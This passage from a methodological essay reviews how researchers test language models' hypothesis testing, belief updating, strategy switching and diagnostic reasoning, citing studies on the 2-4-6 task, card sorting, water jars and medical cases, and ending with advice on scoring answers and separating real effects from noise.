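With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved more games, although the share of its tests that were incompatible fell from one in three to about one in eight. It solved only six or seven more games, but both smaller models show the same pattern. By the ratio alone, reasoning made all three models more biased, yet they found the rule more often. This may be because the ratio counts only the tests a model submits, while a model that reasons can also reject a guess in its trace by checking it against earlier answers. The ratio is therefore safest for comparing models in the same mode, or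 one model under two prompts, and only alongside the success rate.

Jhaveri and colleagues also used a task that developmental psychologists designed for children. Some objects in a group are "blickets", which activate a machine, and the solver must find out which objects are blickets and what rule activates the machine. The rule may be that any single blicket is enough, or that all of them must be on the machine together. Suppose the machine turns on with objects A and B. Removing B can show whether A is enough, but adding C and seeing the machine stay on provides little information.

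Higher ratios again went with more success across models. When Qwen3-32B reasoned, the prompt to think in opposites raised its ratio from 0.54 to 1.31 and its success from 57% to 86%. Without reasoning, the same prompt raised its ratio from 1.00 to 1.33 but lowered its success from 64% to 56%. A model that can't work out what the answers mean doesn't benefit from running more incompatible tests.

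The habit also transferred between tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on number games that the same models had played under the opposites prompt. Both then did better on blickets without the prompt, though not as well as untrained models given the prompt. The trained 8B model also corrected more of its wrong answers to competition maths problems when told to try again. It solved 60% of one set within five retries, compared with 33% before training. The 32B model showed no clear gain on these problems.

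### When testing the expected case is sound

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), Klayman and Ha objected to the view that testing cases that should fit one's guess is a bias. They call this habit a positive test strategy and show that its value depends on how the guess relates to the hidden rule. The table uses their examples for a solver who believes the rule is "rises by two".

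| Hidden rule | Compared with the guess | A test that fits the guess | A test that doesn't fit the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising numbers | Broader | Always gets "yes", so it can't refute the guess | 2-4-7 gets "yes" and refutes it |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1-3-5 gets "no" and refutes it | 4-6-2 gets "yes" and refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | 1-3-5 gets "no" and refutes it | Always gets "no", so it can't refute the guess |

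Wason chose a rule from the top row, where the positive test strategy has to fail, but it is the only strategy that works in the bottom row. Klayman and Ha argue that it is a good general habit under realistic conditions. Suppose an astronomer has a theory about which stars have planets. If planets are rare, a star predicted to have none will almost always turn out to have none, whether the theory is right or wrong. Observing a star predicted to have planets is a much stronger test of the theory.

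People can also succeed with fewer incompatible tests, as the Qwen3 models did. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment that labelled sets of numbers "DAX" and "MED" instead of "right" and "wrong". The participants solved the 2-4-6 task much more often, yet ran even fewer tests that they expected to fail. They treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of it, which were the sets that could refute their guess about DAX.

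Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, criticise Jhaveri and colleagues for not tracking how each guess relates to the hidden rule. In their version, a model sees three words, such as the names of three vertebrates, and has up to 20 turns to find the hidden rule, which is a broader category such as "animals". The first guess is usually too narrow, so testing words that don't fit the guess is usually the right choice.

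Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% and GPT-OSS-120B 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best among the models without reasoning training, solving 41%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests fit its own guess, compared with 66 to 82% for the models without reasoning training. Models that made fewer tests that fit their own guess generally solved more games, as expected from the game's design.

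Bertolazzi and colleagues also report the conclusive falsification rate, the share of tests that refuted the current guess. It was 49.5% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick. This is a better measure than the ratio, because a test like 6-4-2 that fails to refute the guess does not raise the rate. But a model can also get a high rate by making bad guesses, which are easy to refute. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, 59.2%, although GPT-5.2-Chat solved more games.

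### Scoring a test by its expected information

A fairer score asks how much a test can be expected to reduce the uncertainty about the rule, whichever guess the solver currently favours. The uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities pᵢ of the candidate rules:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits. The expected information gain of a test x is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

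EIG(x) = H(before) − E[H(after the answer to x)]

If two of the four equally likely rules predict "yes" and two predict "no", either answer leaves two rules. This reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so the test yields 1 bit. If all four predict the same answer, the test yields nothing. With a three-to-one split, there is a 75% chance that three rules remain (1.58 bits of uncertainty) and a 25% chance that only one does (0 bits). The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the test yields 0.81 bits.

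Here are five tests that a solver could try after seeing 2-4-6, with four candidate rules.

| Test | Rises by two | Rising | All even | All positive | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 bits |
| 1-3-5 | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.81 bits |
| 1-2-3 | no | yes | no | yes | 1 bit |
| 6-4-2 | no | no | yes | yes | 1 bit |
| −1, −3, −5 | no | no | no | no | 0 bits |

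If a solver believes the rule is "rises by two", scoring by the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests treats 1-3-5 as a sign of bias, although it is nearly as informative as the best tests. The same scoring treats −1, −3, −5 as a good test, even though its answer is certain in advance. Testing 6-4-2 might not refute the solver's guess, but it always eliminates two of the four rules. Testing both 1-2-3 and 6-4-2 always identifies which of the four rules is correct.

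Late in a game there is less left to learn, so even a perfect question yields few bits of information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) therefore divides each question's expected information gain by the remaining uncertainty, which makes questions from different turns comparable.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) scored questions this way in the board game Battleship, where players search for hidden ships. It translated each question into a program and ran it on many possible boards to see how the answers would split. It found that 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's had no expected gain, because the answers already followed from the information available to the model.

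In biology, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the next experiment. One prompted a model to choose, and the other used a trained model's predictions to calculate how much information each experiment was expected to yield. The first experiment chosen by calculation yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the one chosen by the best prompted model. The same trained model supplied the beliefs used to measure the information, which may have favoured its choices.

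The score has two limits. The tester needs a list of the candidate explanations and their probabilities, and a model may be considering explanations that aren't on the list. The best single question also isn't always the best start to a series. In simulated games of Twenty Questions, *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that the question with the highest immediate gain sometimes differed from the one with the highest expected gain over the next two to five questions, especially early in the game.

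### Whether research agents revise their hypotheses

In open-ended research nobody can list all the hypotheses, so testers look instead at what an agent does with its results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science. Some tasks were routine, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example by adding reagents to a solution to find out which ions it contained.

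Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of reasoning traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, updates and so on, and linked the related steps. The table shows how common some of the resulting patterns were.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
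| It revised a belief after a result refuted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent, for example because its first hypothesis was right. It therefore doesn't mean that agents ignored three quarters of the results that contradicted them. To measure how often agents revise after contrary results, the tester has to count the contrary results, or plant some, and report the share that led to a revision.

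Even in the tasks that depended on hypotheses, agents left evidence unused in 60% of traces. The labels seem reliable, since Claude's labels matched people's on 95.7% of the items in 25 traces, slightly more often than people's labels matched each other.

The labels cover only what an agent writes, however. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that an agent planning its own materials science research explicitly revised its beliefs only when it had to keep a register of hypotheses, with a probability for each and the evidence behind every change. Agents in the larger study may therefore have made some of the missing updates without recording them, because nobody asked them to.

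### Early closure in medical diagnosis

Premature closure is doctors' term for settling on a diagnosis before the evidence justifies it. Medical cases suit this kind of test because the evidence arrives in stages and the final diagnosis is known.

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed models 1,050 published cases, one observation at a time. After each observation, the model could wait or make a final choice from ten diagnoses. Three AI models had marked the point at which the evidence first ruled out the other nine diagnoses, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. The table shows results for three of the nine models tested. Accuracy is calculated over only the cases each model answered.

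| Model | Answered too early, reasoning off | Answered too early, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

All seven models tested both with and without reasoning answered too early more often with reasoning on. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 13.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so it must often have answered with hardly any useful evidence. The models may have treated each message as a question to answer instead of using the option to wait, which is a different fault from weighing the evidence badly. They did have the medical knowledge, since making a model wait until the marked point raised accuracy by 30 to 48 points on the cases it had answered too early.

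Changing the order of the early observations changed the outcome in 29 to 53% of cases. A tester would need to compare this rate with how often the outcome changes across reruns in the original order to find out how much of it is run-to-run variation.

An early answer does less harm if the model can revise it. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 cases into pieces, told 11 models to wait until they had enough information to answer, and let them revise their answers. Over 55% of answers still came within the first two turns. On one set of 600 cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.5% of the time and its final ones 94.8%, about the same as when it saw the whole case at once (95.5%). Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, improved from 38.5% to 68.3%, but reached 79.0% when the researchers withheld the question until the end, so answering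 early apparently made its final answers less accurate.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds and made them request the evidence themselves. The models requested 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, and those that requested more were generally more accurate. Every model scored lowest on weighing alternative diagnoses.

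Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, or sticking to a first impression. They write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but by their own counts the rates were 66% and 49%. Half of the correct first diagnoses later lost full marks, mostly because the third round required a more exact subtype. This stricter standard and the difficulty of some cases could explain much of the 66%. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its faulty first diagnoses and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14.

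*CLIMB* (2026) provides more direct evidence of anchoring. Each simulated patient had at least two conditions, and the analysis covered cases in which the condition suggested by the opening complaint was no more severe than another. A separate model call, which never saw the doctor model's hypotheses, estimated how strongly the transcript supported each condition. The condition suggested by the opening complaint led by 8 points at the start and by 16 when the doctor model stopped asking questions. A real increase would mean that the doctor model's questions favoured that condition, but the intervals around the two figures overlap, so the increase is uncertain.

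Some models also choose a diagnosis when none of the options is right. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 exam questions, and five frontier models still picked an answer 55 to 81% of the time. Prompts that stressed safety reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. As with impossible maths problems, models may do badly partly because the exam format seems to demand a choice.

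### Whether beliefs move with the evidence

A model can also consider several hypotheses but adjust its confidence in them badly. Probability theory gives an exact standard for this adjustment. If the four candidate rules for 2-4-6 each start at 25% and the answer to 1-2-3 is yes, "rising" and "all positive" should each go to 50% and the other two to zero.

Where nobody knows the right probabilities, a tester can still check whether the changes are predictable. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70%, and expects the next report to raise it to 80% on average, should say 80% already. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a measure. They had GPT-4o rate the belief that a model's text expressed before and after each stretch of reasoning, then fitted a line to the changes:

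Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b_prior + ε

Here b_prior is the earlier belief, Δb is the change and ε is the error. The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model's initial view tends to strengthen.

When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average slope was 0.04 for forecasting questions and 0.10 for debates about values. A slope of 0.10 means that if one belief starts 50 points higher than another, the gap grows by five points with each step.

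An underconfident model can get a positive score even if it reasons well. If 90% of the claims that it rates at 70% are true, for example, sound reasoning will raise those ratings on average. Underconfidence is unlikely to explain the forecasting results, because larger scores there went with less accurate forecasts. However, He and colleagues studied only the models' own reasoning, not their response to new evidence from outside.

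*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested that response in Twenty Questions and a second environment, where a program could calculate the correct probabilities. The models' beliefs were far off after a few answers, and relying on those beliefs cut the success rate by at least 30%. Turning on reasoning substantially improved the updates in Twenty Questions. The models then applied the right formula, and most remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

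Other tests have found errors in opposite directions. In repeated games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B changed its beliefs by about the right amount at first and by too little later. In searches for promising molecules, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that every model read more into new data than a rational agent would. A test that uses only strong evidence would catch underreaction but could miss overreaction, so the strength of the evidence should vary across items. If two rules start out equally likely, a result that favours one by three to two should raise that rule's probability to 60%, and a result that favours it by nineteen to one should raise it to 95%.

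## Testing whether a system changes a strategy that has stopped working

In Wason's 2-4-6 task the hidden rule never changes, so a solver who finds it has finished. But in real work, many methods succeed for a while and then fail. A program that collects prices from a website, for example, works until the site changes its layout. A tester can reproduce this by rewarding one method until the system uses it reliably, and then changing what counts as correct without telling the system.

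### The card-sorting test

Psychologists have studied this kind of switching since the 1940s with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Four cards stay in front of the player: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The player matches each new card to one of the four and learns only whether the choice was correct. The hidden rule is to match by colour, shape or number. After a run of correct choices, often ten, the rule changes without notice.

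In this sequence, the player has been matching by colour, and the rule changes to shape after card 1.

| New card | Player's choice | Feedback | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three green circles | Two green stars (colour) | Correct | The old rule still holds |
| 2. Two red circles | One red triangle (colour) | Incorrect | Unavoidable error |
| 3. One blue star | Four blue circles (colour) | Incorrect | Perseverative error |
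| 4. Four yellow triangles | Two green stars (no match) | Incorrect | Random error |
| 5. Three blue triangles | Three yellow crosses (number) | Incorrect | Reasonable guess at the new rule |
| 6. Two yellow circles | Four blue circles (shape) | Correct | Correct switch |
| 7. One green cross | Three yellow crosses (shape) | Correct | The player keeps the new rule |

A total of four errors would hide their different causes. On card 2 the player couldn't have known about the change. On card 3 the player had just learned that colour no longer worked and used it anyway. On card 4 the player's choice didn't match the new card in any respect, so the player may have misread the card or lost track of the task. The error on card 5 helped the player find the new rule, because it left shape as the only possibility.

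A low count of perseverative errors isn't always a good sign, because a player who never works out the first rule has nothing to persevere with. The usual way of counting also needs care. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, use this formula:

PE = Σᵢ I(rᵢ = r_prev and rᵢ ≠ r_current)

Here rᵢ is the rule the player uses on card i, r_prev is the previous rule, r_current is the current one, and I is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula counts card 2 as well as card 3, so even a perfect player makes one "perseverative" error at each change. That player then has two rules left to try and picks the wrong one half the time, so most of its errors after a change are perseverative by this count.

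### Human-level scores and scores near chance

Hao and colleagues gave a 64-card test to 30 people and to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which each took it ten times per condition. The models either saw pictures of the cards or read descriptions of them, and either answered immediately or reasoned in writing first. The rule changed after ten correct choices in a row. The table shows average results per run with written descriptions. The last column is calculated from the error counts.

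| Player | Rules completed | Perseverative errors | Other errors | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.3 | 11.6 | 28.7 | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, immediate answer | 0.4 | 10.1 | 29.9 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, immediate answer | 0.5 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 39% |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 4.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with reasoning | 4.8 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 84% |
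| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 5.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 87% |
| People | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 85% |

With written reasoning, all three models did about as well as people. Claude completed five rules per run, so about five of its 6.3 perseverative errors were unavoidable.

The averages for immediate answers greatly understate perseveration. A run tests switching only if the model completes the first rule, because the rule doesn't change until then. GPT-4o did this in only three of its ten runs, so all its perseverative errors must have come from those three, which works out at about 39 errors in the roughly 52 cards that remained. The same calculation gives about 32 errors in 48 cards for Claude. When these models found a rule without written reasoning, they mostly kept using it long after it had stopped working.

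De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested six open text models, from Gemma-2-9B to Qwen2-72B, and two open models that can read pictures. Each model received 102 cards, and the rule changed after 10 to 15 cards whether or not the model had learned it. With instructions adapted from those given to people, the models chose correctly 12 to 41% of the time, compared with a published figure of 77% for healthy adults.

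A player who picked one of the three attributes at random would score about 33%, so most of these models had probably not learned the rules. Only 2 to 9% of their choices were perseverative errors, compared with 12% for people, but this doesn't show that they were more flexible. The test mostly measured whether they could find a rule, because they rarely learned one well enough to test whether they could abandon it when it stopped working.

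De Langis and colleagues also told the models to keep the same rule after "correct" and choose a different one after "incorrect", but these instructions were not enough to make the models carry out the strategy. They raised Llama-3.1-70B from 31% to 50% and Qwen2-72B from 32% to 48%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell slightly. Organising the same advice under headings raised Qwen2-72B further, to 52%, but cut Gemma-2-27B from 41% to 20%.

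The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since the commercial models scored 37 to 39% when they answered immediately, close to the open models' results. Their results differ mainly on how much reasoning helps. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 47% with the human instructions and 53% with the added strategy, but 22% with the headings. A reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B did no better than the ordinary version.

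Both small reasoning models often reached the 30,000-token limit before they finished reasoning about which card to choose. Qwen3-8B also questioned rules that were working, writing in one trace, "the feedback was correct. But maybe the rule changed?" Written reasoning probably helps only when a model can compare the cards reliably, follow the feedback and then stop reasoning.

### What a near-perfect player's errors look like

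The result for stronger models held up in a larger comparison. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same three commercial models, along with o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and 120 people. People and models got the same instructions, which warned that the rule could change. The rule changed after eight correct choices in a row. DeepSeek-R1 did as well as people, and the other four models did better. Changing the temperature and the wording did not qualitatively change GPT-4o's choices.

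"Non-human" in the title refers partly to the errors. The four models that beat people made mostly perseverative errors, while people made mostly other errors. This pattern doesn't show that the models were rigid, because a near-perfect player should show it too, making one unavoidable perseverative error at each change and few errors of any other kind.

People can also make more perseverative errors than other errors. The 30 people whom Hao and colleagues tested did so, as did the healthy adults in the published figures that de Langis and colleagues used (12% of choices against 9%). The participants recruited by Li, Zhang and colleagues, who were about 19 years old on average, seem to have been the exception. Because one error at each change is unavoidable, a tester can subtract it before comparing players.

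### Instructions and pictures

Small changes to the instructions can also change the results. Hao and colleagues had told the models that the rule would never combine two attributes. When they removed that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 2.6 rules instead of 4.8, GPT-4o 3.5 instead of 4.6, and Claude 4.7 instead of 5.0. Without that sentence, "red triangles" could be the rule, so a model that tests combinations is solving a harder problem. A slower switch under those instructions may not mean that the model is still using the old rule.

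Pictures made the task harder for two of the three models. With reasoning, GPT-4o completed 2.5 rules and Gemini 2.9 when they were shown the cards as pictures, though Claude still completed 4.8. All three identified every colour and shape correctly, but GPT-4o and Gemini miscounted the symbols on 2 to 3% of cards. One misread card can lead a model to abandon a rule that still works, because the resulting "incorrect" looks like a change of rule.

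To check whether the models were recognising a famous test, Hao and colleagues rewrote it as a task about alien planetary systems, replacing shapes, colours and numbers with orbits, atmospheres and moons. The results hardly changed, so the models probably did not depend on the familiar wording, though they could still have recognised the test's structure.

### Cards that fit more than one rule

Some cards match the same option on two attributes. In an example from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), the new card shows two red triangles and one option shows two green triangles, so they match by both number and shape. If that option is incorrect, the player can eliminate both rules. If it is correct, the player can't tell which of the two applies.

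An ambiguous card can also hide a rule change. If the rule has just switched from number to shape, a player who still matches by number is told "correct" on this card. It would be wrong to score the resulting delay as perseveration, because the player has no evidence of the change until a later card.

The easy version of the test by Haznitrama and colleagues has the usual three rules. The hard version adds the card's background colour as a fourth and controls where the ambiguous cards appear: nowhere, only on the first card after a change, or on all the later cards. A player completes a rule with five correct choices in a row, and the score is

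S = (1/N) Σᵢ 5/gᵢ

where N is the number of rules in the test and gᵢ is the number of choices the player needed for rule i. Rules that the player never completes add nothing. Someone who makes one error and then five correct choices scores 5/6, or 0.83, for that rule.

The researchers tested 10 models and later 11 people. The people played both with and without a list of their earlier choices and the feedback they received. The list matters because a model's input contains the whole history, while people normally have to remember it. The table shows the scores for five of the models.

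| Player | Text, easy | Text, hard | Pictures, easy | Pictures, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| People, with history | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| People, without history | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

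An early version of the study compared the models with a calculated human "worst case" of 0.71 on the easy cards and 0.56 on the hard ones. Eight of the ten models scored above 0.71 on the easy cards in text form. The people tested did much better than the worst case, so most of the models' apparent advantage disappears. In all four versions, GPT-5 scored slightly below people who could see their history, but the gaps were small compared with the differences between individual people.

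Haznitrama and colleagues don't give separate scores for the three arrangements of ambiguous cards, so the results don't show how much the ambiguity mattered. They do separate two kinds of failure. They define a perseverative response as choosing a rule that feedback has already eliminated since the last rule change. Unlike the usual count, this excludes the unavoidable first error after a change. A failure to maintain the rule is an error after three correct choices in a row.

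These measures distinguish models that a single score would group together. On the hard text version, GLM 4.5V never lost a rule once it had made three correct choices, but when there was an eliminated rule to avoid, it chose one 68% of the time. On the easy picture version, Grok 4 Fast chose an eliminated rule only 20% of the time but made errors on 43% of cards after apparently learning the rule. Grok scored 0.84 on the easy text version and 0.34 with pictures, so much of its trouble may have come from reading the pictures, which can't explain GLM's failure on text.

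Notes helped some of the weaker models. When GLM 4.6V was given a list of the attributes that its last six choices had matched and the feedback on each choice, its score rose from 0.19 to 0.43 on the easy picture cards and from 0.06 to 0.41 on the hard ones. Across the six models given notes, the gains were not statistically significant. Naming the attributes in the notes also removed some of the work of reading the pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of remembering the feedback.

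A good score may not predict performance on other kinds of switching. Haznitrama and colleagues compared the hard text scores with a test of how well models perform when a conversation moves from one task to another. The correlation was 0.24, which was not significant, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

### The water jars

In card sorting, the player gets feedback when a rule has failed. A solver can also keep using a familiar method without that feedback, because the method still works or because the solver never checks for a simpler one. Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 by asking participants how they would measure out a given amount of water using three jars of different sizes, A, B and C.

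| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

In the first problem, the solver fills jar B with 127 units, pours off 21 into A, and then fills C twice from B, leaving 127 − 21 − 6 = 100. Several problems of this type teach this long method. In the second problem the long method still works, but filling A and pouring off 3 is easier. In the third, only the short method works.

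*Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) describes the original experiment on mental set, or the Einstellung effect, as 11 problems in two sets. Participants showed the effect in the second set, where they used the direct method less often than the indirect one. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) applies the idea to language models and illustrates it with the sum 5 + 2 + 3 = ? + 3. A pupil used to adding and subtracting works out 10 − 3, although the two 3s cancel and leave 5 + 2.

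The long method is inefficient on the second jar problem but still correct, so a model that uses it has done nothing wrong if nobody asked for the shortest solution. Only the third problem tests whether the model drops a method that no longer works. A solver who applies the old method to it without checking gets 42, which is useful for scoring.

The original jar problems appear in many books, so a tester should use new numbers. The tester should also pose the final problem by itself in a fresh conversation, and in another conversation after unrelated problems equal in number to the training problems. If the model fails only after the training problems, habit is the likely cause. If it also fails after the unrelated problems, the cause may be the length of the conversation.

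Most of the related evidence on language models concerns habits they bring to the test. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) used puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort 16 clues into four groups and some clues seem to belong to several. It found that the models of the time fixated on misleading clues. Malek and colleagues found a similar fixation using trivial versions they wrote of famous puzzles. In both cases the misleading idea came from the model's training or from the clues themselves, whereas Luchins created the habit during the experiment. So of these tests, only his jar problems can show how quickly a habit forms.

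### Changing direction within a reasoning trace

During a reasoning trace, a model has to judge for itself whether its method is working. It may leave a good approach too early or keep a bad one too long. Models in the card-sorting studies showed signs of both errors. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose for a few cards after a new rule began and then dropped sharply, as if the model had found the rule and then abandoned it. GLM 4.5V kept returning to rules that feedback had eliminated.

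In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of reasoning traces with human thinking. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science and looked for them in 192,000 traces from 18 models and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. Three of the elements bear directly on switching strategies: choosing a strategy, monitoring whether it is working, and backtracking to an earlier step.

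The models used nearly every element, but at different points from people. They most often started building a solution before working out what the problem required, whereas successful reasoning in both groups began by identifying the important features and constraints. On loosely defined problems, the models monitored their own progress less than people did. Committing early and monitoring little could plausibly lead a model to stay with a bad approach too long, but the study measured what the traces contained and did not test whether a particular change of approach would have helped.

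Failure was also harder to see in the models' traces. When people went wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on their own uncertainty, whereas the models' traces remained highly coherent even when they were wrong. Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that the elements in a trace predicted a correct answer less well for models than for people. A tester therefore can't assume that a trace with a clear plan and no hesitation is going well.

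The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a DeepSeek-R1 trace from the study with very few explicit changes of strategy, and reports that people moved more flexibly between ways of representing a problem. It adds that the findings may not apply to commercial reasoning models. Some of the difference may also lie in what people and models put into words, because people who think aloud are asked to report their thoughts, whereas a model's trace is a by-product of training to reach correct answers.

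Prompting a model to reason in a better order can improve its accuracy. For dilemmas, Li, Kargupta and colleagues instructed models to identify the conflicting values first, then list possible resolutions, and then trace the consequences of each. This raised the strongest models' accuracy on dilemmas by 18.8 percentage points. Similar guidance raised their accuracy across all loosely defined problems by 9.7 points, but weaker models lost accuracy. The strongest models could therefore reason in a more effective order than the one they used by default. The gains don't show that more frequent changes of direction would help, because the guidance supplied a whole plan.

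Counting phrases such as "Alternatively" or "Let me try another approach" can't show whether a system changed its strategy or whether the change helped. Harder problems lead to more changes of strategy and more wrong answers, so switching could look harmful even if it helped every time. These phrases also don't guarantee a real change, as Yang and colleagues found when they inserted unrelated reasoning.

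A direct test uses the method for planting errors, but plants a decision instead:

1. Find a point where the model changes its approach, and cut the trace just before it.
2. Add "I'll continue with this method" and sample 16 continuations.
3. Add "I'll try a different method" at the same point and sample another 16.
4. Check that each continuation did what the added sentence said, and compare the shares of correct answers.

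If 12 of the 16 continuations succeed when the model stays with its method and only five succeed when it switches, the original switch was probably premature. If the figures are reversed, the switch was a good one, but it may still have come late. To find out, the tester repeats the comparison at earlier cuts. If switching was already the better choice 2,000 tokens earlier, the model stayed with the old method too long. All the continuations need the same token limit, because a new method may fail only because it runs out of tokens.

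## Scoring the answers and telling an effect from noise

In the last example, the model succeeded in 12 of 16 continuations when it kept its method, but only 5 of 16 when it switched. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real. This conclusion holds only if the tester scored the answers correctly and each answer counts as separate evidence. In tests with reworded problems, one or both of these conditions often fail.

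### Scoring by form and scoring by meaning

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 sets of instructions. The sets differed only in phrasing and answer format, for example using numbered options instead of lettered ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

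These figures came from a rigid scoring method in which a program took the listed option with the highest probability as the model's choice, regardless of what the model would have written. Hua and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. The standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point. The order of the four open models also became much more stable. The average rank correlation between sets of instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the order never changes.

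Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the prompt is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy but weaker for individual answers. When people checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some instructions and wrongly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The averages hardly moved because the changes cancelled out. The study reworded only the instructions, so it provides little evidence about the effect of rewording the problems themselves.

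A good scoring program can match a model judge. On the MATH benchmark, a program that simplified expressions and recognised equivalent forms gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge's. A program like this is the better choice for numbers and formulas because it always gives the same answer the same score. A judge is more useful when a right answer can take many forms.

The tester also has to decide how to score replies that contain no usable answer. Długosz and colleagues, who re-tested GSM-Symbolic, had eight models write their solutions as code and counted code that failed to run as a wrong answer. With one of the prompts, leaving those replies out changed whether the results for two models were statistically significant. Phi-3.5-mini's drop in accuracy on the new versions went from just significant to not significant (p = 0.067), and Llama-3-8B's rise went from not quite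 significant to significant (p = 0.017).

### When to check a judge against people

A model judge's grades for free text need checking against human grades, especially when the variants change the style of the replies. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, note that model judges are biased by an answer's position and length, and that they favour their own writing. If a reworded question leads to longer replies, a judge that favours length will score them higher even when they are no better.

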